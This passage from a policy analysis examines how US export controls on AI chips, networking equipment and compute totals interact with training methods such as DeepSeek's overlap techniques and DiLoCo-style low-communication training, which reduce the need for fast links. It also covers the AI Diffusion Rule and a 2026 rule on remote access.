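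However, the paragraph covers very little of an AI cluster. A note excludes internal connections such as backplanes and buses, all passive equipment, and two types of controller, "network access controllers" and "communications channel controllers." Fiber and copper cables are passive, and a network adapter fits the definition of a network access controller. An Ethernet switch can carry any kind of traffic, so it is hard to describe as specially designed for combining computers, and BIS would not put it in Category 4 anyway. An optical module is a component of such a switch or adapter.

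The equipment most likely to be covered by 4A003.g is a switch for NVLink or a similar protocol, because it is designed to make many processors work as one. But a seller could argue that a switch inside a rack is an internal connection and so is not covered. In practice, 4A003.g leaves out almost all of the scale-out network.

### Who makes the parts

When the Bureau of Industry and Security added products to the list in 2022, it targeted what it called "key gateway items," which Chinese organizations need but China does not make. Network parts vary widely in how well they fit this description.

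| Part | Main suppliers | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell, Cisco | Small in open sales; Huawei makes its own |
| Network adapters | Nvidia, Broadcom, Intel, AMD | Huawei, cloud companies and start-ups |
| Optical modules | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent | More than half of world sales |
| Lasers for fast modules | Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom, Mitsubishi Electric | Weak in the fastest types, stronger in simpler ones |
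| Signal processors for modules | Marvell, Broadcom | Very small at the highest speeds |

China depends most on foreign suppliers for switch chips and signal processors. In 2020, Broadcom had 62 percent of Ethernet switch chip sales in China, Marvell 20 percent, Taiwan's Realtek 16 percent and the Chinese chipmaker Centec less than 2 percent, according to Centec's prospectus. These figures are old and exclude chips that companies such as Huawei make for their own equipment, but no Chinese supplier has come close to displacing Broadcom in large data centers.

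Chinese companies, by contrast, lead the market for optical modules. In a ranking for 2023 by the market researcher LightCounting, they were seven of the ten largest suppliers, with Innolight in first place. An American ban on selling modules to China would therefore achieve almost nothing. American data centers buy large numbers of these modules, so a Chinese ban on selling them to the United States would do real damage.

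Chinese companies that assemble the modules depend in turn on lasers and signal processors that come largely from the United States and Japan. The signal processor is a small chip that cleans up the electrical signal, and two American companies supply most of the fast ones. Based on market share alone, the signal processor looks like the best part to control.

### Possible license requirements

Few published proposals would require a license for network parts. Much of the work on limiting clusters puts the limit in the AI chip or at the edge of an inspected pod. Tang and Tran discuss remote access, location checks and workload monitoring, but not network equipment. Patel and colleagues describe Huawei's optics in detail and count network manufacturing among China's strengths. They urge stricter controls on memory and on the machines, servicing and chemicals that chip factories need. Still,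 the existing rules suggest several forms a control on network parts could take.

BIS could amend 4A003.g to remove its exclusion for network adapters. At the present limit of 2.0 GB/s, the paragraph would then cover cards in ordinary business servers, so BIS would have to raise the limit to something like 50 GB/s. Even then, the control would cover adapters that cloud companies use for storage and databases, and a buyer could get around it by installing two slower cards for each AI chip instead of one fast one. The paragraph comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, including Russia, that coordinate export controls and change their common list only by consensus. The United States could act alone, as it did with 3A090, but it would then have to persuade other producing countries one by one.

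A limit on switch chips would be harder to avoid because few companies make the fastest ones. It would make large clusters more expensive but wouldn't prevent them. Suppose each of 8,192 AI chips needs one 400-gigabit connection to a network without bottlenecks. If every switch has *k* ports, two layers of switches can connect *k*²/2 chips and three layers can connect *k*³/4. The top switch chips of 2023 have 128 such ports, so the buyer needs two layers and 192 switches. A buyer using switch chips from around 2018, which have 32 ports, needs three layers, 1,280 switches and twice as many links between switches.

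The older network would be slower to respond and would fail more often. But with 1,280 switch chips for 8,192 AI chips, it would use far fewer switch chips per AI chip than CloudMatrix, which has more switch chips than AI chips. Centec has developed switch chips with twice the capacity of the 2018 generation, but it needs a factory that can make them. The fastest switches also carry the ordinary traffic of large data centers, so civilian use is a further problem for controls.

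Controls on signal processors would affect fewer bystanders than controls on switch chips, but Huawei has already found a way to do without the processors. Its CloudMatrix uses "linear" modules, which leave out the signal processor and rely on circuits in the chips at either end of the cable. These modules work only over short distances and take careful engineering, so other Chinese companies might find them difficult to use. The control would therefore be weakest against Huawei, which builds the largest domains.

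Lasers have fewer substitutes. A control on them would need Japan's cooperation. China could retaliate directly, because many of these lasers are made of indium phosphide, which China has required licenses to export since February 2025.

China also has leverage over Nvidia. In 2020, it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which made the InfiniBand equipment Nvidia now sells, on condition that Nvidia keep supplying the Chinese market on fair terms. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the deal's conditions. A US ban on network equipment would make Nvidia's position even more difficult.

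The United States already controls network parts by restricting who can buy them. Huawei has been on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's main blacklist, since 2019, and Centec since 2023. Selling either company an American switch chip requires a license. The rules on Chinese supercomputers can similarly apply to any part, even a cable, if the seller knows it is going to one. These controls don't restrict civilian trade, but a seller may not know who the real buyer is. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company.

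Huawei's history is the strongest evidence against relying on network controls. The company has needed a license for American network parts since 2019, and has since built a domain five times the size of Nvidia's. A general control would hurt other Chinese companies more, because many of them still buy Broadcom and Nvidia equipment. It might slow them for a few years, but it would also push them to buy from Huawei, which already has an alternative and is trying to make it a standard.

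### What happened to the computer controls of the 1990s

The United States faced this problem in the 1990s, when it controlled exports of powerful computers by rating each complete machine. The rating, composite theoretical performance, was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From 1996, exporters needed a license to send computers rated above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers, in a group of countries including China, Russia and India.

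Those limits drew on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study in which Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart asked which computers a government could realistically control. They looked at how large and expensive a machine was, how many units were in use, whether independent dealers sold it, and how easily its owner could expand it. By these criteria, a government could control a Cray supercomputer that filled a room and needed the maker's engineers, but not a machine that fit under a desk and sold in the thousands. They concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by about 1997.

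In 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, objected that the study lacked empirical evidence that such machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. So the government had relaxed its limits partly because of a forecast that nobody had properly tested.

In a later study with Homer, published in 1998, Goodman and Wolcott distinguished a machine's performance as sold from its "end-user attainable" performance, meaning the performance of the largest configuration its owner could assemble without the vendor's help. A seller could legally ship a small machine, and the buyer could then add processors. An export rule based on the machine as shipped would not cover this expansion, much as the present rules do not cover the growth of an AI cluster after the sale.

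Clusters of ordinary computers were a more serious problem because their owners did not need a special machine. In 1994, engineers at NASA joined 16 personal computers over Ethernet into a system called Beowulf, and universities around the world soon copied it. If each computer was rated at 1,900 MTOPS, none needed a license, although 16 together had a theoretical rating of more than 30,000. These clusters were good at problems that split into independent pieces, but much worse at simulations whose parts had to exchange data constantly, because the networks of the time were slow.

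In December 2000, GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective because it focused on individual machines and could not stop countries of concern from linking many uncontrolled computers to exceed the limits. GAO also considered MTOPS an outdated measure and recommended that a panel of experts look for alternatives. By then the government was repeatedly raising the threshold to keep up with the market. In January 2002 the threshold reached 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 civilian limit.

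In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the rating with adjusted peak performance, which counts 64-bit calculations and gives extra weight to machines with vector processors, the type used in traditional supercomputers. The new measure was simpler, but it still gave no combined rating to a cluster of ordinary servers, because its instructions exclude computers joined by a local area network. The threshold also kept rising, from 0.75 in 2006 to 29 by 2022, and a commenter told BIS that it would soon be 70.

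The measure still exists in entry 4A003, but it is of little use for AI because it counts only 64-bit arithmetic, and an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about 30 times as fast. When BIS wrote its AI controls in 2022, it returned to a more basic unit, the single chip.

This history is a reason not to rate complete machines, but it also shows why network parts would be difficult to control. By Goodman and his colleagues' standards, optical modules are about as hard to control as any product could be, since they are small, cheap and widely sold, and many of the largest makers are Chinese. AI chips are much easier to control. The builders of Beowulf could buy both their processors and their network from ordinary dealers, whereas a Chinese company today can buy most of the network that way but has to compete for a limited supply of Ascend chips or apply for a license to import better ones.

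## Training methods that tolerate slow links

Developers can also make up for a slow network in software. Some reorganize an ordinary training run so that the chips keep computing while data is in transit. Others use low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Reorganizing the work helped DeepSeek cope with the slower links of the H800, but it would not make a large run workable under the 1 GB/s limit in BIS's example. Low-communication training probably would, although the largest model trained this way over the internet used at most 20 groups of chips at a time.

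### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

In 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down for China. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Later stages brought the total to 2.79 million chip-hours, not counting earlier research and test runs.

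DeepSeek spread the model's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and at first moving tokens between chips took about as long as computing. Each token goes to eight experts, which could sit in eight different servers. To cut the traffic, DeepSeek placed 32 experts in each server and limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The sending chip transmits one copy to each of those servers over InfiniBand, and a chip there passes it over NVLink to the chips that hold the chosen experts. InfiniBand, the slower network, therefore carries at most four copies of a token instead of eight. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts in 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision.

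DeepSeek then overlapped most of the remaining traffic with computation. Its DualPipe software pairs the forward pass of one portion of text with the backward pass of another. While the tokens of one portion travel to their experts, the chip works on the other portion. Without this overlap, the chip would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek reported almost no delay from expert traffic with DualPipe, though the method requires keeping two copies of the parameters in memory.

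By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, DeepSeek's chips sustained about 35 percent of their 16-bit peak. Meta achieved a slightly higher 40 percent with Llama 3.1 405B, but DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) later described the problems the slow links had caused. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because NVLink, which in practice delivered about 160 GB/s in one direction, was too slow for it. Up to 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks handled communication instead of arithmetic, and the programming became more complicated. The paper does not estimate the total delay. Some of these problems would also arise on H100s, which have the same 50 GB/s links between servers and would need much of the same forwarding.

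The number of chips mattered more than the speed of the links between them. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". At the same efficiency, a full-size cluster would have finished the main training in a week.

DeepSeek has since published its communication software, so other developers can use it without repeating the work. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, November 2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model of about one trillion parameters on shared public computers in the European Union. The computers' architecture and links had made such a run look unfeasible.

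Overlapping communication with computing still requires a fairly fast network. DeepSeek's expert traffic ran at more than 40 GB/s per chip, while BIS's example would allow 256 chips to share 1 GB/s. If an exchange takes 260 seconds and the computing takes one second, overlapping them can hide at most one second of the exchange.

### DiLoCo step by step

Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, in late 2023. Suppose that M groups of chips each hold a complete copy of a model, with identical parameters θ. Each group trains on its own share of the text for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer, and sends nothing to the others. The copies drift apart, so that group m ends up with parameters θₘ. Each group then calculates how far it has moved:

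Δₘ = θ − θₘ

The groups exchange these differences and average them:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

Finally, they apply an outer update to the parameters they started from, treating the average difference as if it were a gradient:

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

All the copies are now identical again, and the next round begins.

For example, one parameter might start at 1.00, and two groups might move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. Subtracting that from 1.00 gives 0.92, which is the average of the two copies. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also has momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so it would move the parameter below 0.92 if the parameter had been falling for some time. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this produced much better models than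 plain averaging.

Each exchange is as large as in ordinary training, because it includes one difference for every parameter. DiLoCo reduces communication by exchanging only once every H steps, and H was typically 500 in the original work. Those experiments used models with at most 400 million parameters. Most runs also started from a model that had already been trained for 24,000 ordinary steps, which makes it hard to judge how efficiently DiLoCo used its computing power.

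### Spreading out, skipping and compressing the exchange

In basic DiLoCo, the link is unused for most of a round and then has to carry the whole model while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The groups continue training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps later. This lowers the peak bandwidth as well as the average. Streaming DiLoCo also reduces each exchanged value to 4 bits, with little effect on the model.

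All groups still had to keep the same pace, so one slow or broken group could delay the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, removes that requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, combines them, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends the result back. A group that fails can rejoin later.

Ignoring slow groups altogether made the trained model worse. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight groups on two generations of Google's chips. The slowest groups trailed by 18 percent, and the researchers deliberately added some further variation. When the program waited for all eight groups, it lost 16 percent of the available time. When it went ahead with as few as one, it lost no time, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short wait while the chips were computing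 anyway brought the score back to 37.0.

In Pluralis' *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, each group averages its parameters with only a few others instead of with all of them, and changes spread through the network over several rounds. Tests of this approach have used models of up to about a billion parameters.

The strongest compression in a large run comes from SparseLoCo, the method used to train the model Covenant-72B. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) explains that each group divides its differences into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each value sent takes 2 bits, and its position in the block takes another 12. Each block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, or 0.22 bits per parameter, about 146 times less than sending every value in 32 bits. The group keeps what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's differences,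 so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

In a 2025 scaling-law study, Charles and colleagues at Google examined whether such methods remain effective as models grow. They trained models of increasing size with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo, and fitted curves to the results. At a given model size, splitting a run among more groups generally made the model worse, but this effect shrank as models grew. With careful tuning and few groups, DiLoCo could do better than ordinary training. The largest models had about 10 billion parameters, so applying the curves to a model of several hundred billion is an extrapolation.

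### The largest decentralized runs

Covenant-72B is the largest published training run over ordinary internet connections. It has 72 billion parameters, about seven times as many as INTELLECT-1, an earlier DiLoCo-type run. The table compares three models trained over the internet with two trained in conventional clusters, using test results from Lidin and colleagues. MMLU consists of four-choice exam questions, so guessing scores about 25 percent. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

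| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% |

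Covenant-72B roughly matches the two conventional models, scoring higher on one test and lower on the other. The comparison is not controlled because the models differ in their training text and recipes, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU. It was trained with a different method, which compresses the data exchanged at every step, and the tested version came from the first run of an unfinished project.

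Up to 20 groups contributed to each round of Covenant-72B's training, typically with eight B200s each. Anyone could join, and a validator checked each update on samples of text before accepting it. A group trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then paused for 70 seconds to exchange updates, so it spent 94.5 percent of its time computing. The earlier INTELLECT-1 run spent about 82 percent of its time computing, with pauses of more than eight minutes. These percentages don't measure how fast the chips ran. Judging by the reported batch sizes, Covenant's chips ran at about a quarter of their peak speed while they were computing.

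Lidin and colleagues give the link speeds as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which is hard to reconcile with a 70-second pause. Each compressed update is about 2 GB, and a group has to download up to 19 of them, or 37 GB, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits (62.5 megabytes) per second. Including the upload, the groups would have spent just over 60 percent of their time computing. The numbers fit better if the stated speeds apply to each chip instead of each group of eight. Even then, the connection was slower than BIS's limit of 1 GB/s.

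The run was also small by the standards of leading companies. It took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, one-eightieth of Llama 3.1 405B's total. A single group of 256 H100s, as in BIS's example, could have done the same work in under two months without exchanging any data with chips outside the group.

Google's experiments offer better comparisons, because its researchers trained the same kind of model with both decoupled and ordinary methods. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that, with eight decoupled groups, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.8 on image tasks, against 70.1 and 58.7 with ordinary training. The scores were similarly close for models of up to 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a company post, describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four US regions more than 20 times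 faster than with conventional methods. The links between regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second (0.25 to 0.6 GB/s), which is also below BIS's limit.

### The 70-billion-parameter example with rare updates

In the earlier example, a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on sixteen groups of 256 H100s. Each step takes one second of computing, and exchanging the gradients at 1 GB/s takes another 260. If the groups use DiLoCo and exchange updates every 500 steps, the exchange adds an average of 260 / 500, or about 0.5 seconds, to each step. Reducing the updates from 16 bits to 4 lowers this to about 0.13 seconds. The run then takes 13 percent longer than it would on an unrestricted network, instead of about 260 times as long. Streaming could hide even that delay, since the link would be busy for only a fraction of the time.

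No published run of this size has exchanged updates so rarely. Covenant-72B exchanged them every 30 steps, INTELLECT-1 every 100, and Google's recent tests every 24. Lidin and colleagues say INTELLECT-1's longer interval made learning worse. With Covenant's settings, each of the sixteen groups would download about 29 GB every 30 steps, which would add about one second per step. The company's run would go at half speed but still be about eight times faster than training on one group.

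Covenant needed less bandwidth because its groups had only eight chips and took 40 seconds per step. A group of 256 chips finishes each step much faster, so it needs a faster link. Newer chips also shorten each step and so increase the bandwidth needed.

The table shows how long each step spends on exchanges under BIS's limit and under the two lower limits researchers have proposed for inspected pods. A group training alone takes about 17 seconds to complete a step.

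| Limit per group | Every step, 16 bits | Covenant's settings | Every 500 steps, 16 bits | Every 500 steps, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 260 seconds | 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 1 MB/s | 3 days | 16 minutes | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 125 KB/s | 24 days | 2 hours | 70 minutes | 17 minutes |

At 1 GB/s, combining groups is worthwhile under all of the low-communication settings. At 1 MB/s and below, it is not worthwhile under any of them, because the company would finish sooner using one group.

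The example assumes that the model learns as much from each step as in ordinary training. With sixteen groups diverging for 500 steps between updates, it would probably learn somewhat less, and the company would need more steps to reach the same quality. If it needed 20 percent more, the run with 4-bit updates would take about 36 percent longer than on an unrestricted network. The number of extra steps grows with the number of groups, and the company would find out how many it needed only by trying.

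The example also leaves out idle time. If one group runs 10 percent slower and the other groups wait for it, the whole run slows by about as much. Google's decoupled version avoids most of this waiting.

Low-communication training handles chip failures better than ordinary training. If each chip fails once a year, 4,096 chips have about eleven failures a day, and each one can stop an entire ordinary run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 150,000 chips with this failure rate. An ordinary run spent 72 percent of its time on useful work, or 88 percent if it could continue without the failed part. A run split into eight decoupled groups reached 98 percent. With 1.2 million chips, the figures were 27, 58 and 88 percent, respectively. Google's post shows only the 27 and 88 percent figures, which makes the advantage look larger than it is over a conventional run that can continue without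 the failed part.

### Training across several data centers

Large companies have their own reason to train in more than one place: limits on power and cooling. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single sites, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect sites across regions. The industry calls this "scale-across" networking.

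Companies have trained models across multiple clusters for several years, and Lockwood's notes on *multicluster training* collect public statements about the practice. Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites. Each unit of 4,096 chips held a copy of the model, and the units exchanged gradients at every step. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Microsoft says its network between AI data centers carries up to 400 terabits per second.

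These companies could build fast links, so they did not have to tolerate slow ones. A commercial service now offers something similar on a smaller scale. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes two data centers 83 kilometers apart, connected by 12 strands of leased fiber, that customers can use as one cluster. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a page by one of the suppliers, gives the link's capacity as 136 terabits per second and its round-trip delay as 0.9 milliseconds. At that capacity, which is 17,000 times BIS's limit, the 260 GB exchange in the example would take about a sixtieth of a second. However, the link could give only about 340 chips their usual 50 GB/s each, so developers would keep expert and tensor traffic within each site.

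Distance is therefore a weak obstacle for a company that can lease fiber and whose chips have no built-in networking limit. A rule that counted the chips in each building separately would miss a cluster spread across several buildings.

Low-communication training is more useful to someone who cannot get such a connection, or who wants to use whatever chips are available. Google tested the second case by letting groups of chips join and leave during a run. With four permanent groups and up to twelve temporary ones, training took 62 percent of the time needed with the four alone, with no clear loss of quality. Ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80 percent. Google has also mixed chips of different generations in one run. A buyer under export controls could in principle do the same with older Nvidia chips, H20s and Huawei's Ascends, although making them work together would take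 a lot of software.

### Reinforcement learning and the links inside a group

Reinforcement learning has little need for these methods, because separate groups of chips can generate attempts at a task independently. But the speed of generation depends on the links inside each group. Zhao and colleagues call that speed a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning, and calculate how fast DeepSeek-V3 could write a single reply if every chip held one expert. For each new token, data has to travel to the experts and back in all 61 layers. Over 50 GB/s links, this limits a reply to about 67 tokens per second even under ideal conditions. In a rack of 72 chips with 900 GB/s links in each direction, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. The developer can generate many replies at once, so total output falls proportionally less with slower links, but each long attempt takes longer to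 finish.

A limit on the size of the high-bandwidth domain could therefore slow reinforcement learning considerably. BIS's example would not have, because it let 256 chips communicate at full speed.

### How much a networking limit still achieves

There is a fairly strong case that the networking limit BIS proposed in 2023 is obsolete. Google and the participants in Covenant-72B have since trained models over links slower than 1 GB/s, with results close to those of ordinary training. The method is public, and anyone can use it without modifying a chip.

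The method could in principle work for much larger runs. Repeating the Llama 3.1 405B run in 60 days would take about 73 groups of 256 H100s. If they exchanged 4-bit updates every 500 steps, the exchange would add about 0.8 seconds to a step of five or six seconds. But the run would use more than three times as many groups as Covenant-72B did, and a model more than five times as large. Covenant's own settings would be of little use at this scale, because each group would have to download the updates of 72 others, adding about 27 seconds per step.

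Defenders of networking limits can reply that a regulator could set a lower limit. Scher and Thiergart derived their figure of 125 KB/s by assuming that a cheating government could reduce its traffic ten-thousandfold. In Google's simulated comparison, the reduction was from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second, or about 240-fold. Exchanging 4-bit updates every 500 steps would reduce traffic 2,000-fold. Both reductions are smaller than the one Scher and Thiergart assumed, so their limit still has a safety margin, though a narrower one than before. A limit that low requires inspectors, or a product designed much more carefully than the one BIS described, because operators also have to load models and serve users over the restricted connection.

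Even a networking limit that no longer prevents a training run can delay it. A developer whose training slows to half speed needs twice as many chips to finish on time, and one who is short of chips cannot easily add more. This effect is much weaker than BIS intended, and it will shrink further as the training methods improve.

Low-communication training needs at least as many chips as ordinary training, and usually slightly more, because the model learns less from each step. Each group of chips must also hold a complete copy of the model while training it. By the earlier estimate of 16 bytes per parameter, that takes about 18 H100s for a 70-billion-parameter model, 102 for Llama 3.1 405B and 250 for a trillion-parameter model. A developer therefore cannot train a leading model on thousands of home computers and still needs many groups of data-center chips, which export controls already cover.

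With training methods that tolerate slow links, the chips no longer have to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, and that a government breaking a treaty would probably spread out its training to avoid detection. They therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centers.

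## Controls on the total compute a buyer or data center can use

A government can limit the total computing power that a buyer or data center has, instead of limiting how chips connect. Such a limit applies regardless of the size of a high-bandwidth domain or the speed of its links. But the government has to decide which chips to add together, and US rules have at various times added up those in a physical space, a country, a company and a data center.

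### Supercomputers defined by volume

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first of these limits in October 2022. Along with its chip thresholds, it published an end-use control (a license requirement based on an item's intended use) on supercomputers in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a combined peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic meters), roughly a machine room with 6,500 square feet of floor.

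The control matters most for chips that BIS does not list individually, such as the H20. The H20 is rated at 44 teraflops in 32-bit arithmetic, so about 4,550 of them in one room would count as a supercomputer, regardless of how they were networked.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticizes the 2022 rules for underestimating what a company could do with many weaker chips, and its *Where the Chips Fall* adds that BIS put too much weight on link speed. Both are fair criticisms of the chip thresholds, but the supercomputer control did count weaker chips together. CSIS also argues that chipmakers could have sold chips with "configurable" link speeds and raised them later. At least formally, the 2022 limit prevented this, because it expressly covered chips that could be programmed to reach the listed speed.

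The weak point of the supercomputer control was its volume limit. It covered only systems that reached 200 petaflops within 41,600 cubic feet. Suppose a Chinese company had put 4,000 H20s in each of two buildings 200 meters apart and joined them with fiber. Each building would have stayed below 200 petaflops, and the two together would have exceeded the volume limit. The fiber would have added about a microsecond to each message between the buildings, which hardly affects training. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, those 8,000 chips could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in just over three months.

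Another problem is that the definition does not count calculations with 16 bits or fewer, where chipmakers have made most of their recent gains. An H100 can do up to 67 teraflops at 64 bits, so about 1,500 H100s meet the definition of a supercomputer. It takes about 2,500 of Nvidia's GB300s to meet it, although each is two and a half times as fast as an H100 at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training.

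### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 BIS switched to a measure designed for AI. Its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion," usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set limits in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A license applicant had to add up the TPP of every chip in an order, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade rules. For example, an eight-chip H100 server has an aggregate TPP of 8 × 15,832, or about 127,000.

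The rule required a license for listed AI chips almost everywhere. Most companies had to comply by May 15, 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' guide, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Buyers in 18 allied countries were largely exempt, and BIS would normally have refused licenses to buyers in arms-embargoed countries. Most other countries each received an allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

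Large cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for an authorization that did not draw on these allocations. In return, a company could place at most 25 percent of its computing power outside those countries. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, BIS also counted chips owned by the company's parents and subsidiaries, so a company could not lower its total by moving chips to an affiliate.

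A company could import a small quantity of chips, up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s), without a license and without using up its country's allocation. Because BIS set the limit in TPP rather than in number of chips, the same limit allowed only about 450 GB300s.

None of these limits applied to networks. A country could have put its whole allocation into one cluster, and ten companies that each bought 1,700 H100s could together have matched the cluster Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The rule was meant to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries by limiting how much computing power accumulated in a country.

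China's Commerce Ministry condemned the rule as an abuse of export controls. Chip companies and several US partners also objected. BIS never enforced the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### Renting instead of buying

Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China had needed a license for advanced chips even if it wanted them for a subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement into its own worldwide license requirement. Because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was not enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether it had stopped enforcing that part too. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified in May that BIS was still enforcing it.

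But the Malaysian subsidiary could still rent the same chips. A customer can send text and code to a foreign data center and get back a trained model without receiving a chip. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by a Washington law firm, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network is not an export. BIS confirmed that position in 2014.

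Chinese companies turned to cloud access early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the US blacklist, rented access to A100s through third parties. Tang and Tran call cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, built a business supplying Chinese customers with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) explains. US authorities now suspect the company of diverting chips to China as well.

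### The November 2026 rule

On November 19, 2026, BIS brought this kind of rental under the chip controls. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a license to supply listed AI chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The requirement applies wherever the data center is located, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

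Under the rule, the license still applies to the chips, and the remote access service determines whether they need one. Some accounts, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe the rule as treating remote access itself as an export, which is not quite accurate. Wiley concludes that BIS "materially narrows" its old position on cloud computing but leaves part of it in place.

This approach also lets BIS respond when a data center changes its customers. Under US export rules, changing a chip's end use or end user within the same foreign country counts as a transfer, even if the chip stays in its rack. A data center that bought its chips for European customers therefore needs a license if it later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. It also applies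 to chips built into foreign-made servers, however small the American share.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a 90-day deadline of February 17, 2027, for data centers that already had such customers. Those that continue without a license "face future export restrictions." The wording suggests that BIS was less sure of its power over services that need no new chips, where its obvious threat is to cut off later supplies. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind "contestable."

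Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users of shops and social networks, are exempt because BIS believes they do not pose the same security threat. Companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, therefore do not need licenses for chips used to rank videos. But the same chips can train a language model, so whether the exemption applies depends on what the operator runs on them, which can change from week to week.

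A second part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of their total computing power. This applies even to the first chip sold to a start-up from Singapore. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporters file reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly.

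Following an executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" (SI) wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence." The change doesn't widen the rule's scope, because the chips it covers are still those in entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the control list.

### How much computing 12 million TPP allows

Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data center can provide up to 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for newer chips. The last column gives the combined peak 16-bit speed of that many chips, in petaflops.

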